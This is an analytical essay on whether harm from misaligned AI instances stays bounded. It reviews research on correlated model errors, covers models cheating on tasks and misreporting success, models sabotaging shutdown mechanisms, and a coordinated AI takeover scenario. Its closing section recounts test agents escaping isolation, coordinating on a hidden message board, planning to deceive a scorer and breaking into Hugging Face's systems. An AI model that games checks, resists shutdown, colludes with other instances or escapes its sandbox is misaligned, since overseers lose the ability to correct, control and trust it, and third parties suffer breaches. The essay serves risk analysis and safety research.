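A contract can have lasting effects through people who know nothing about the run's goal. Suppose an agent wants to favour one supplier and signs a two-year contract at $5,000 a month. The run may last ten minutes, but the company faces $120,000 in payments unless it can cancel or show that the agent had no authority to sign. The supplier's staff will send the invoices as part of their normal work.

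Scheduled programs and contracts are usually easier to find than a trait hidden in training data. A company can list its scheduled programs, read its contracts, and require a person to approve anything that commits it for more than, say, a month. But it still has to know what to look for. A large company may have thousands of scheduled programs, and one that removes entries from a log every night would look much like the rest.

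## Whether instances of one model fail independently

Memory notes and scheduled programs connect one run to another. But runs can also go wrong together without any connection, because they share the same weights and often the same kind of task. The independence premise is that misalignment in one run doesn't make misalignment in others more likely, which rules out these shared failures. Whether the premise holds depends on how much people already know about the model.

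### One bent coin, many tosses

If you know that a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, seeing one toss doesn't help you predict the next. If you don't know the coin's bias, several heads in a row are a good reason to expect another, even though no toss affects any other. Statisticians call such tosses conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent given the coin's bias.

Once a language model's weights and context are fixed, the sampling program draws each run's tokens separately, so a failure in one run doesn't cause a failure in another. But all runs in a given situation share the same failure rate, and nobody knows its true value, so the first observed failure is a reason to expect more.

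If 1,000 runs each have a 1% chance of failing and are independent, we should expect 10 failures with a standard deviation of about 3, and more than 20 would be very unusual. If the correlation between any two runs is 0.1, the expected number is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 32. If all the runs fail together or not at all, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of 1,000.

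The variance of the number of failures, which is the square of the standard deviation, is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. Here N is the number of runs, p is each run's chance of failing, and ρ is the correlation between two runs' failures. In the example, Np(1 − p) is 9.9, and the bracketed term is 1 when ρ is zero and 100.9 when ρ is 0.1. Even a weak correlation has a large effect because the formula multiplies it by N − 1.

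A correlation of 0.1 could arise if a new model has a 1 in 11 chance of having a flaw that makes 11% of its runs fail, and no run fails without the flaw. Before anyone knows whether the model has the flaw, any given run has a 1% chance of failing. After one failure, the chance that the next run fails rises to 11%. There is a 10 in 11 chance that none of the 1,000 runs fail, and a 1 in 11 chance that about 110 do.

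When harms add up, correlation doesn't change the expected damage, but it still matters if people can handle only a limited number of failures at once. A team that can repair 50 failures a day would almost never fall behind if the runs were independent, but with the possible flaw it has a 1 in 11 chance of facing 100 a day.

A shared flaw is also easier for the defender to find. If 11% of runs fail, a test of 100 runs would miss the flaw less than once in 100,000 tries, and one repair to the model could then fix every run. Testing works only if it reproduces the situation that triggers the flaw.

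### Thirty answers worth about one

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both kinds of independence on the same data. They asked 15 open models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and recorded how many powers of ten each of the 2.51 million answers was from the truth.

On any one question, a model's answers varied independently around its average, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Across questions, however, the errors of two answers from the same model typically had a correlation of 0.906, so if one answer to a question was far too high, the others usually were too.

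Averaging thirty answers therefore typically reduced the error by only 1.7% compared with a single answer. The reduction would have been 74 to 79% if each model's answers had scattered evenly around the truth. N answers with correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is about 1.1 for these thirty. By the same formula, the 1,000 runs with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and adding more runs would never raise that above ten.

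Prompts can also be a shared cause. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran some of their models with two versions of the prompt. For one of these models, the errors in answers from the same team then had a correlation of up to 0.65, even on the same question. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no shared pattern in one model's separately drawn answers, but a pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass used the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. An operator who puts the same instructions at the top of a million runs adds this kind of shared cause.

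### The "hot mess" study

The best evidence for the independence premise concerns how consistently a model makes mistakes. In a blog post, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that very intelligent AIs might be a "hot mess", inconsistent and self-defeating, instead of single-mindedly pursuing a wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, tested the idea by giving a model the same task at least 30 times.

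The study splits the model's error into bias² + variance. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and all its runs share it. Variance measures how much the runs differ from that average. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is C, a model that always picks B has only bias, while one whose picks vary among all the options has a lot of variance. The study's main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, where every run makes the same mistake, to 1, where the mistakes have no common direction.

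The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. They answered science and general-knowledge questions, fixed real software bugs, and answered questions about topics such as their own survival. In all of these settings, their errors became less consistent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. On the same question, attempts with longer reasoning than usual were also much less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

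The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent ones on the hardest. In small networks trained to imitate a simple procedure for finding the lowest point of a curve, bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like "industrial accidents" than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The example also shows that a high share of variance in a model's errors doesn't indicate how much harm they cause. The models studied date from mid-2025, so newer ones might behave differently.

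The study is good evidence that long runs of one model often make different mistakes on the same task, but weaker evidence about whether they fail together. Suppose a thousand agents each write a program that should pass ten tests, and each program fails one test, chosen at random. By the study's measure for coding tasks, 90% of the error is variance, even though all thousand programs are broken.

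### What the critics and authors said

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that a ratio can't show whether an AI is safe. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent but would rarely go wrong, and RobertM saw no reason to conclude that it wouldn't pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would still be much better to have, and that any goal it pursued without being trained to "will not be self consistent across instances, or across time". This is very close to instance-confined misalignment.

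They also disagreed about AIs that behave well during tests in order to do something else later. RobertM said the paper mostly assumed this possibility away. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such an AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. That is right once the AI acts on its plan, but while hiding it, the AI makes only ordinary mistakes, which could be as inconsistent as any other model's.

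One reader pointed out that the measure would count a perfect player of rock, paper, scissors as incoherent, even though unpredictable behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. Another thought the main result was obvious, because harder tasks produce more mistakes of every kind but give no reason to expect more deliberate misalignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggested that longer chains of reasoning can make more of the answer options look plausible, in which case the link between length and inconsistency would come from the questions rather than the model. This explanation matters less for the independence premise, because the runs disagree with each other either way.

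One author agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post. David Johnston defended the basic reasoning in the comments. He argued that an AI whose skills far exceeded its alignment would pursue the wrong goal competently and therefore consistently, so inconsistent failures are evidence against this kind of misalignment. But even he called this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems about right.

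The study also acknowledges a limit in its tasks, which had clear right answers, so what the training rewarded differed little from what people wanted. It raises the concern that bias would come to dominate where the two do differ.

### Habits that every run shares

Ryan Greenblatt describes that kind of bias in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). When he gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult projects, the models often stopped early and said they had finished, played down problems, or cheated without making that clear. On some kinds of very hard task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

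Greenblatt's best guess is that training on hard-to-check work rewarded the models for seeming to succeed. He doesn't think they have a coherent hidden goal. Because the same training shaped every run, runs tend to fail in the same way even if none has a goal beyond its own task and nothing passes from one to the next.

Using a second instance as a reviewer helped, but not reliably. In one project, Greenblatt had several agents try to raise a score and asked another to merge their work. One of the several had cheated blatantly, but the merging agent didn't mention it until Greenblatt asked, when it immediately said it had noticed. So a reviewer can share the habit it is supposed to catch.

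Most of this evidence comes from one person's experience with two models, on tasks unusually likely to bring out such behaviour. Greenblatt also gave about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be much smaller within a year.

How much a habit like this makes agents fail together depends on how an operator assigns the work. Suppose there are 50 types of task, and agents cheat half the time on one type and never on the others. If a thousand agents work on a random mix of tasks, about ten cheat, and the number varies as it would for independent runs. If they all get the same type of task, chosen at random, there is a 1 in 50 chance that about 500 of them cheat. A mix of tasks therefore protects an operator against weaknesses that only certain tasks bring out, but not against a flaw that shows up in every task.

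Different models often make the same mistakes, so an operator who uses several models to spread the risk may still see them fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that the more accurate ones agreed more. A Google model and one from the AI company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

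Whether instances fail independently matters when one AI checks another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]. For models with rates of 10% and 5%, both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, but about 2.9%, nearly six times as many, if the correlation is 0.36.

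In one test by Gorbett and colleagues, the average correlation between models of the same family was 0.36. Pairing models from different families reduced it to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgments, that share rose slightly. They also cite a panel of nine leading models whose verdicts were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

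Asking the same model again adds little independent information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, ten ratings were worth 1.116 independent ratings and twenty were worth 1.123.

These studies show that a second AI's approval can be much less reliable than it appears. But they all measured mistakes of fact or judgment, which models that learned from similar text would be expected to share, so they don't show that different models share misaligned goals. There is also some evidence about misalignment itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of OpenAI agents involved in an incident with the AI company Hugging Face, and concludes that when one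 instance becomes misaligned because of its context, others are likely to follow.

### The same subgoal, worked out afresh

Runs might also converge because they reason the same way. A login is useful for almost any task on a company's servers, so agents with different tasks might each decide to keep one after they should have given it up. In a discussion of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one commenter argued that an AI that rediscovered such a subgoal in every session would be about as dangerous as one with a single lasting goal. Clearing the memory between runs wouldn't remove the danger, because no run would have to remember anything. Similarly, wiping a message board in the Hugging Face incident didn't stop agents from rebuilding it.

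The argument applies instrumental convergence to separate runs of one model. The article *Instrumental convergence* adds that convergence should increase with skill. Two strong chess engines are more likely to solve a problem the same way than two weak ones, which have their own quirks. If that also applies to AI agents, their useful strategies could become more alike while their mistakes continued to differ.

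Shutdown experiments partly test whether instances of one model fail independently. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with the mechanism, some models did so in up to 97% of trials. At that rate, about 970 of 1,000 separate runs would resist shutdown, even if none of them communicated.

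The DeepMind team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Palisade's set-up and found no clear sign of a survival drive. The model was trying to finish its task and often took the shutdown warning to be part of the puzzle. When the team changed the instructions to say that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. The same change worked on o3 and o4-mini.

One of the post's authors thought this mattered a great deal, because people who can set each run's goal in plain words can also give it limits that take priority over the goal. The commenter doubted that such patches would scale, because an instruction about shutdown wouldn't stop an agent from, say, reporting its user to the government. A defender of the approach conceded that a general instruction to obey the user's intent wouldn't have been enough here, because the model wasn't sure what the user intended.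 Schlatter and colleagues found, to their surprise, that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where operators usually put their rules.

The DeepMind result is reassuring about lasting goals, but it doesn't show that instances fail independently. Every run gets the same wording, so a single sentence can correct or mislead nearly all of them.

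Not all the proposed subgoals follow as easily as keeping a login. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper, argues that a rational agent doesn't have to preserve its own goals. If that's right, there is less reason to expect runs to converge on resisting retraining. But an agent can keep a login to finish its task without caring whether its goals change.

### When runs want different things

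A defender of the bounded-damage argument can reply that two runs with the same subgoal can still be rivals. If two agents each want a server to themselves, each has a reason to expose the other. Mallen's point that a reward-seeker would report another instance for a reward supports the same reply.

This reply is good when the agents want something that only one of them can have, or when the harm requires them to cooperate. It is much weaker when the agents don't interfere with each other. For example, a thousand agents that each keep a login are not competing, and they leave the company with a thousand stray logins that a thief could find.

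*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues that powerful AIs with different goals would tend to join forces against people. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares them to a city of feuding sociopaths governed by a few children. The children can reward informers from a treasure chest, but only until the sociopaths are able to take it. The analogy is about AIs strong enough to overpower their overseers, so rewarding informers could still work with weaker AIs.

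In an older talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano imagines a world in which AIs run factories, write most code, and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. If one of them misbehaves, the others can oppose it or alert people, so a single failure usually isn't a serious problem. The danger is that the most capable AIs share a fault and all act on it at the same time, so that this opposition suddenly disappears.

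Such AIs might behave well as long as each expects the others to stop it, but they might all misbehave if each came to expect the others to join in. Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup, where people hold back until they think enough others will take part. If a war made human control look weaker, for example, a few AIs might act, and their success could persuade more to follow.

Past independence is a poor guide to whether instances will fail independently in the future. While every instance expects the others to stop it from misbehaving, people would see few failures, those failures would be unrelated, and the measured correlation between them would be close to zero. The correlation could rise towards 1 if the instances' expectations changed, even if their weights stayed the same.

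Christiano called these conclusions speculative and put their likelihood at "tens of percent". The scenario also requires AIs that can judge what other AIs will do, and enough of them in important positions to take over together. At the time of the talk, he thought people would probably be all right even if every deep learning system turned against them at once.

He would welcome small, isolated failures, such as an AI that seizes control of its own computer for 30 seconds, because they would warn people. But developers would train the next model not to do that. The model might learn to behave well, or it might learn that small attempts get caught and that only a much bigger one is worth making.

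## Small risks multiplied over very many instances

The aggregation premise is that the total harm across all runs stays tolerable. Even if a model's instances fail independently, with no shared flaw that makes thousands of them go wrong together, this premise could be false because there are so many runs.

### The chance of at least one failure

If each run has a chance p of causing some particular harm, the chance of at least one such harm in N independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small. If p is one in a billion, the chance is about 10% over 100 million runs and 63% over a billion. To keep it under 1% over a billion runs, p has to be below about one in 100 billion.

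A service with a million runs a day would take nearly three years to reach a billion runs. But *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times every day, although one query is usually much less than a whole agent run. The paper also makes a small mistake with the formula in a footnote, which implies that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, are nearly certain to produce at least one harmful answer on a given day. They average one a day, but some days have several and others have none, so the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%.

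Even when agents fail independently, one failure can hurt many people at once. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose agents act independently but rely on the same software service. If each incident has a chance s of disrupting that service, and we expect m incidents, the chance of a loss that hits all the firms is 1 − e^(−sm). If s is 1% and m is 100, that chance is 63%.

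A defender can fairly object that none of this shows what p is, and that the argument from large numbers needs evidence about p. Otherwise, anyone can invent a tiny probability and multiply it by a huge number. An agent with no route to a power grid has practically no chance of shutting it down, however many such agents there are. Developers also replace their models every few months, so N should count only the runs that happen before p changes.

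### Why tests miss the rarest failures

That evidence is very hard to get by testing. If a developer runs m tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/m, at 95% confidence. Showing that p is below one in 100 billion would take about 300 billion tests without a failure. At a cent per test, that would cost $3 billion for one kind of failure, and the tests would also have to resemble real use.

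Test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use sets of that size to forecast what would happen in much larger ones. A prompt that produces only refusals in testing may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, and they could often compute that chance from the probabilities the model gives to each token. The largest of these chances rose in a regular way as they sampled more prompts.

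The researchers take the ten riskiest prompts in the test set and convert each prompt's chance q of getting a harmful answer into a score, −log(−log q). The scores fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, and the researchers extend this line to forecast the risk for larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance of a harmful answer among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

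This is useful, but it doesn't get close to one in a billion. Their largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating a millionfold. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, and in most experiments they tracked the probability of one exact harmful sentence. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) goes further and trains models so that such forecasts become more accurate.

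Other researchers make the failure more common, measure it, and then calculate the original rate. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, they give that answer a weight of one thousandth in the estimate. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

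They also showed how misleading a single try can be. They sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times. Wording mattered too. Another model, Phi-4, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when the question was paraphrased. So a rate measured on one prompt is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

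Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated failure rates down to about one in 100,000 using around 1,000 labelled samples. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates they measured directly. They warn that "zero is not a rate". In one evaluation they give as an example, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no instances of a certain misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the 3/m rule, where m is the number of runs, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 900.

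One in 100,000 is still 10,000 times as common as one in a billion. These methods also need someone to choose in advance which failure to look for, and a judge, usually another model, to recognise it. A badly misaligned run might do something nobody had listed, or hide what it does from the judge. Simulating real use avoids some of these problems, but Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, note that OpenAI's simulation of this kind also loses resolution when events are rare enough. Their own method finds rare prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself, but the probabilities it estimates are for an artificial set of prompts, not the prompts users send.

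### Small harms that add up

More common harms can matter too. If each run has a chance p of doing an amount of harm h, the expected total over N runs is N × p × h. When Np is in the thousands, the harm happens routinely rather than as a freak event, and the total is quite predictable if the individual harms are of similar size.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. OpenAI doesn't give the number of users there, but ChatGPT had over 800 million a week around then, so the first group would be about 560,000 people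 and each of the others about 1.2 million.

We can't tell from these figures whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People have psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts without chatbots, and any service with 800 million users will include many such people. OpenAI also says that its detection produces false positives and that small changes in method can change the numbers a lot. To estimate harm from these counts, we would need to know how often the model made things worse. If it did so for one in 100 of the first group, a hypothetical rate, that would be 5,600 people a week.

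Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked more directly at what a model does. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. The most common severe form, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, this would happen about 76,000 times daily.

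The word "potential" matters because most of these conversations contain no evidence of what the user did next. There were signs that the user had taken on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that the user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. At the same volume, that is about 48,000 and 18,000 conversations a day. Some of the users who acted sent messages that the AI had drafted and regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are underestimates, since people rarely come back to report a regret. But classifier errors could also inflate such small numbers. The classifier was within one severity level of human raters over 95% of the time, but it could still have rated moderate cases as severe. The study also had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it what these users would have believed or done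 without Claude.

Many runs share the habit of agreeing too readily, so these cases aren't strictly confined to single instances. The multiplication works the same way for harms that are confined to one instance.

### Agents that get in each other's way

N × p × h also assumes that each run does the same harm whether or not others are active. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when people's agents have to share something. It used 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five recent models in each. In some trials a single coordinator agent served every user. In others each user had a separate agent, and the agents either could or couldn't message each other. Every request was within the models' abilities, so differences between the arrangements mostly reflected coordination.

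In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of computing tokens that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5 as the model, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could talk to each other and 7% when they couldn't. Larger groups made many agents passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

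The gap was smaller in other tasks. When four users' agents tried to get code merged before a deadline, they achieved 81% of the best value with Opus 5, compared with 92% for the coordinator. In a fully booked clinic, the agents had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. When the relevant facts arrived in several calls, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded for 57% of patients with separate agents and 93% with a coordinator. In group food orders and travel bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often. The other agents had usually sent that request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often placed the order before the message reached its context.

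Only some of this is misalignment. In 65 to 77% of the group bookings, an agent overrode another user's request at least once, which that user wouldn't endorse. But a passive agent isn't pursuing a bad goal. The study does show that harm per agent can rise with the number of agents, but its groups never had more than 52 agents, so we can't draw conclusions about millions from it.

The losses were often fixable. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's separate agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, better than the coordinator. A rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the bookings that had failed with Opus 5. But each remedy suited its own setting, and letting only a lead agent check out worked no better than trying again. The amount of the shared resource also matters. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*,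 found almost no overload among AI devices competing for a limited resource, such as charging slots, when there was plenty for everyone.

### The worst of many harms

More runs also make it more likely that one of them causes much more harm than usual. How much more depends on how quickly harms become rarer as they get more severe. Under a power law, the chance that a harm exceeds x is (x/x₀)^(−α), where x₀ is the smallest harm and a smaller exponent α makes very large harms more common. Among N harms, we expect about one to exceed x₀ × N^(1/α), the value of x at which N × (x/x₀)^(−α) = 1. The worst harm therefore grows roughly as N^(1/α).

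If the smallest harm is $50 and α is 1.5, the average harm is $150. The worst of 1,000 harms is about $5,000, the worst of a million about $500,000, and the worst of a billion about $50 million. If severity followed an exponential distribution with the same average, the worst of a million would be only about $2,000 and the worst of a billion about $3,000.

Suppose someone watched 1,000 harmful runs and set B, the most damage that one run can do, at $5,000. After a million harmful runs, that estimate would be a hundred times too low. The worst of a million runs typically does $500,000 of damage, and has about a one in twenty chance of exceeding $3.6 million. If α is 1 or less, the average damage is infinite, and one event can be as large as all the others together.

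A power law for real damage must have an upper limit, because an agent can't destroy more than it can reach. If its bank account has a hard limit of $10,000, the largest payment it can make stays at $10,000 however many runs there are.

Nobody knows α for harm from AI, or whether a power law fits. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of errors from 21 open models. A pure power law wasn't the best fit for any model's errors, and 13 models fitted a stretched exponential, whose tail falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but faster than a power law. But the severity scale had only eight levels above zero, so it couldn't register an error a thousand times worse than the rest.

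Incident records don't settle this either. The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers about 1,500 incidents, but *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats the tracker's severity ratings as a ranking, in which a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. In a set of self-driving car incidents, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that 96% were rated negligible or minor and only three were rated substantial, far too few to estimate a tail. *RiskNet* (2026) fits a power law with an exponent of about 2.5, but to the number of news reports about each incident, which is a poor measure of harm.

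Computer crime is perhaps the closest comparison. According to *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), losses from data breaches and ransomware are heavy-tailed, so a few extreme cases account for most of the total. This makes a heavy tail plausible for losses from agents that handle passwords and company data. But very large events have been too few to test a power law directly, so the comparison gives no reliable exponent.

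### When numbers also help the defence

The best reply for common, small harms is that people can see and correct them. A developer can measure a rate of 0.07% from a few tens of thousands of conversations. OpenAI retrained its model to handle conversations like those described above, and estimates that responses falling short of its standards became 65 to 80% less common. Christiano's low-stakes argument depends on this kind of correction.

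Growth can cancel out a lower failure rate. A service that cuts its failure rate by 80% and then gets five times as many users has as many failures as before. Retraining on users' ratings alone could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

Insurance doesn't undo a loss, but it helps pay for losses when harms are independent and similar in size. In the earlier example of a service that averages ten misaligned runs a day, at $50 of damage each, the yearly total is about $182,500, give or take $3,000, which an insurer can easily price. If the damage per run instead follows a power law with α = 1.5, the average is still finite but the variance is infinite, so the insurer needs far more capital in reserve. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent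 Economy*, warn that with heavy enough tails, selling more policies adds risk faster than it adds premiums to cover it. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the market's growth, but this warning is about the market's limits.

Trout and colleagues report one encouraging trend, though they call the data noisy. From 2023 to 2025, an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The number of incidents still roughly quadrupled. They also see the largest losses rising, from a refund policy invented by Air Canada's chatbot to lawsuits over deaths. We'd expect part of that rise from more use alone, even if the typical incident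 were no more severe.

More runs can also mean more instances checking the others. Suppose each reviewer misses half of all bad runs, independently of the other reviewers. Ten reviewers would together miss only about one bad run in 1,000. If the number of runs grew tenfold, adding only three or four reviewers per run would keep the number of missed cases about the same. But this assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent, and copies of one model often make the same mistakes.

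Operators of a larger service also discover a rare fault sooner, but each day they take to repair it allows more failures. If one in 10 million runs fails in some way, a service with a million runs a day has such a failure every ten days on average, while one with 100 million has ten a day, and its operators will probably notice quickly. If people report one failure in twenty, about 20 occur before the first report at either service. If the repair then takes five days, about 50 more failures occur at the large service and an average of 0.5 at the small one.

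American anaesthetists and their insurers learned from many rare failures by pooling records of malpractice claims and using them to improve practice. Trout and colleagues report that patient deaths fell from one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that many people consider this work a major reason. Each death was a tragedy, but medicine could survive it and learn from it. Such learning doesn't help if a single failure would ruin a whole society.

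## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident as a test of the argument

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents failed together in a way that was serious but not ruinous. OpenAI was testing them and thought they were isolated from the internet and from each other. Without being told to, they escaped, found one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

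The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work at METR and the third at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared the same day, August 26, along with a longer technical report.

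### How isolated agents found each other

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, and ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30 to 40%. There were 198 tasks (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

The trouble started two months earlier, during training. On May 12 an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking other agents to upload the file. Others found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw some of this in late May, but the people who later handled the security response didn't realise how much it mattered. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and the staff on call advised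 that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. By the next afternoon some were leaving messages again, and that night an agent with an impossible task started what became the main board. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they began looking for ways to deceive the scorer. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

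By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and posted them. Many agents hoped that Hugging Face's servers held clues about the scorer. They got in on July 11, and about 700 took part in the attack. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one part of the system to controlling machines in several clusters (groups of connected servers).

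A large share of the runs ended together around 01:30 UTC on July 12. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI didn't realise anything was wrong until July 19, when an alert went off as agents were breaking into its own research systems. It connected the two break-ins a day later.

### What the agents damaged, and what people repaired

The agents ran code on 41 of the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private datasets, and took keys to databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents had attacked it, reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen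 keys. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

Most of this harm was recoverable. Stolen keys, for example, become useless once they are replaced. The exception is the copied data, which can't be made private again. Agents had put some of the private data on public pages, where anyone might have saved it. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's report gives the cost of the cleanup.

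The damage could have been much worse. Fortune (2026) reports that the attackers sent every destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud service with a setting that only simulates the result. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that found a key able to delete or restart running machines and held back because of the ethical risk, although it kept using stolen logins. The recovery premise held up fairly well here, but partly because the agents chose not to destroy things, and the length of their runs would not have prevented them from doing so.

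The incident also shows why it is hard to estimate total harm by watching one agent. Most of the attack's roughly 17,600 actions failed. But when one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, another repeated it and posted the method, and hundreds then dropped other work to join in. Later that day, a different agent managed to run its own commands on the servers. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent could not have reached alone, though they admit it is hard to know how difficult each one was.

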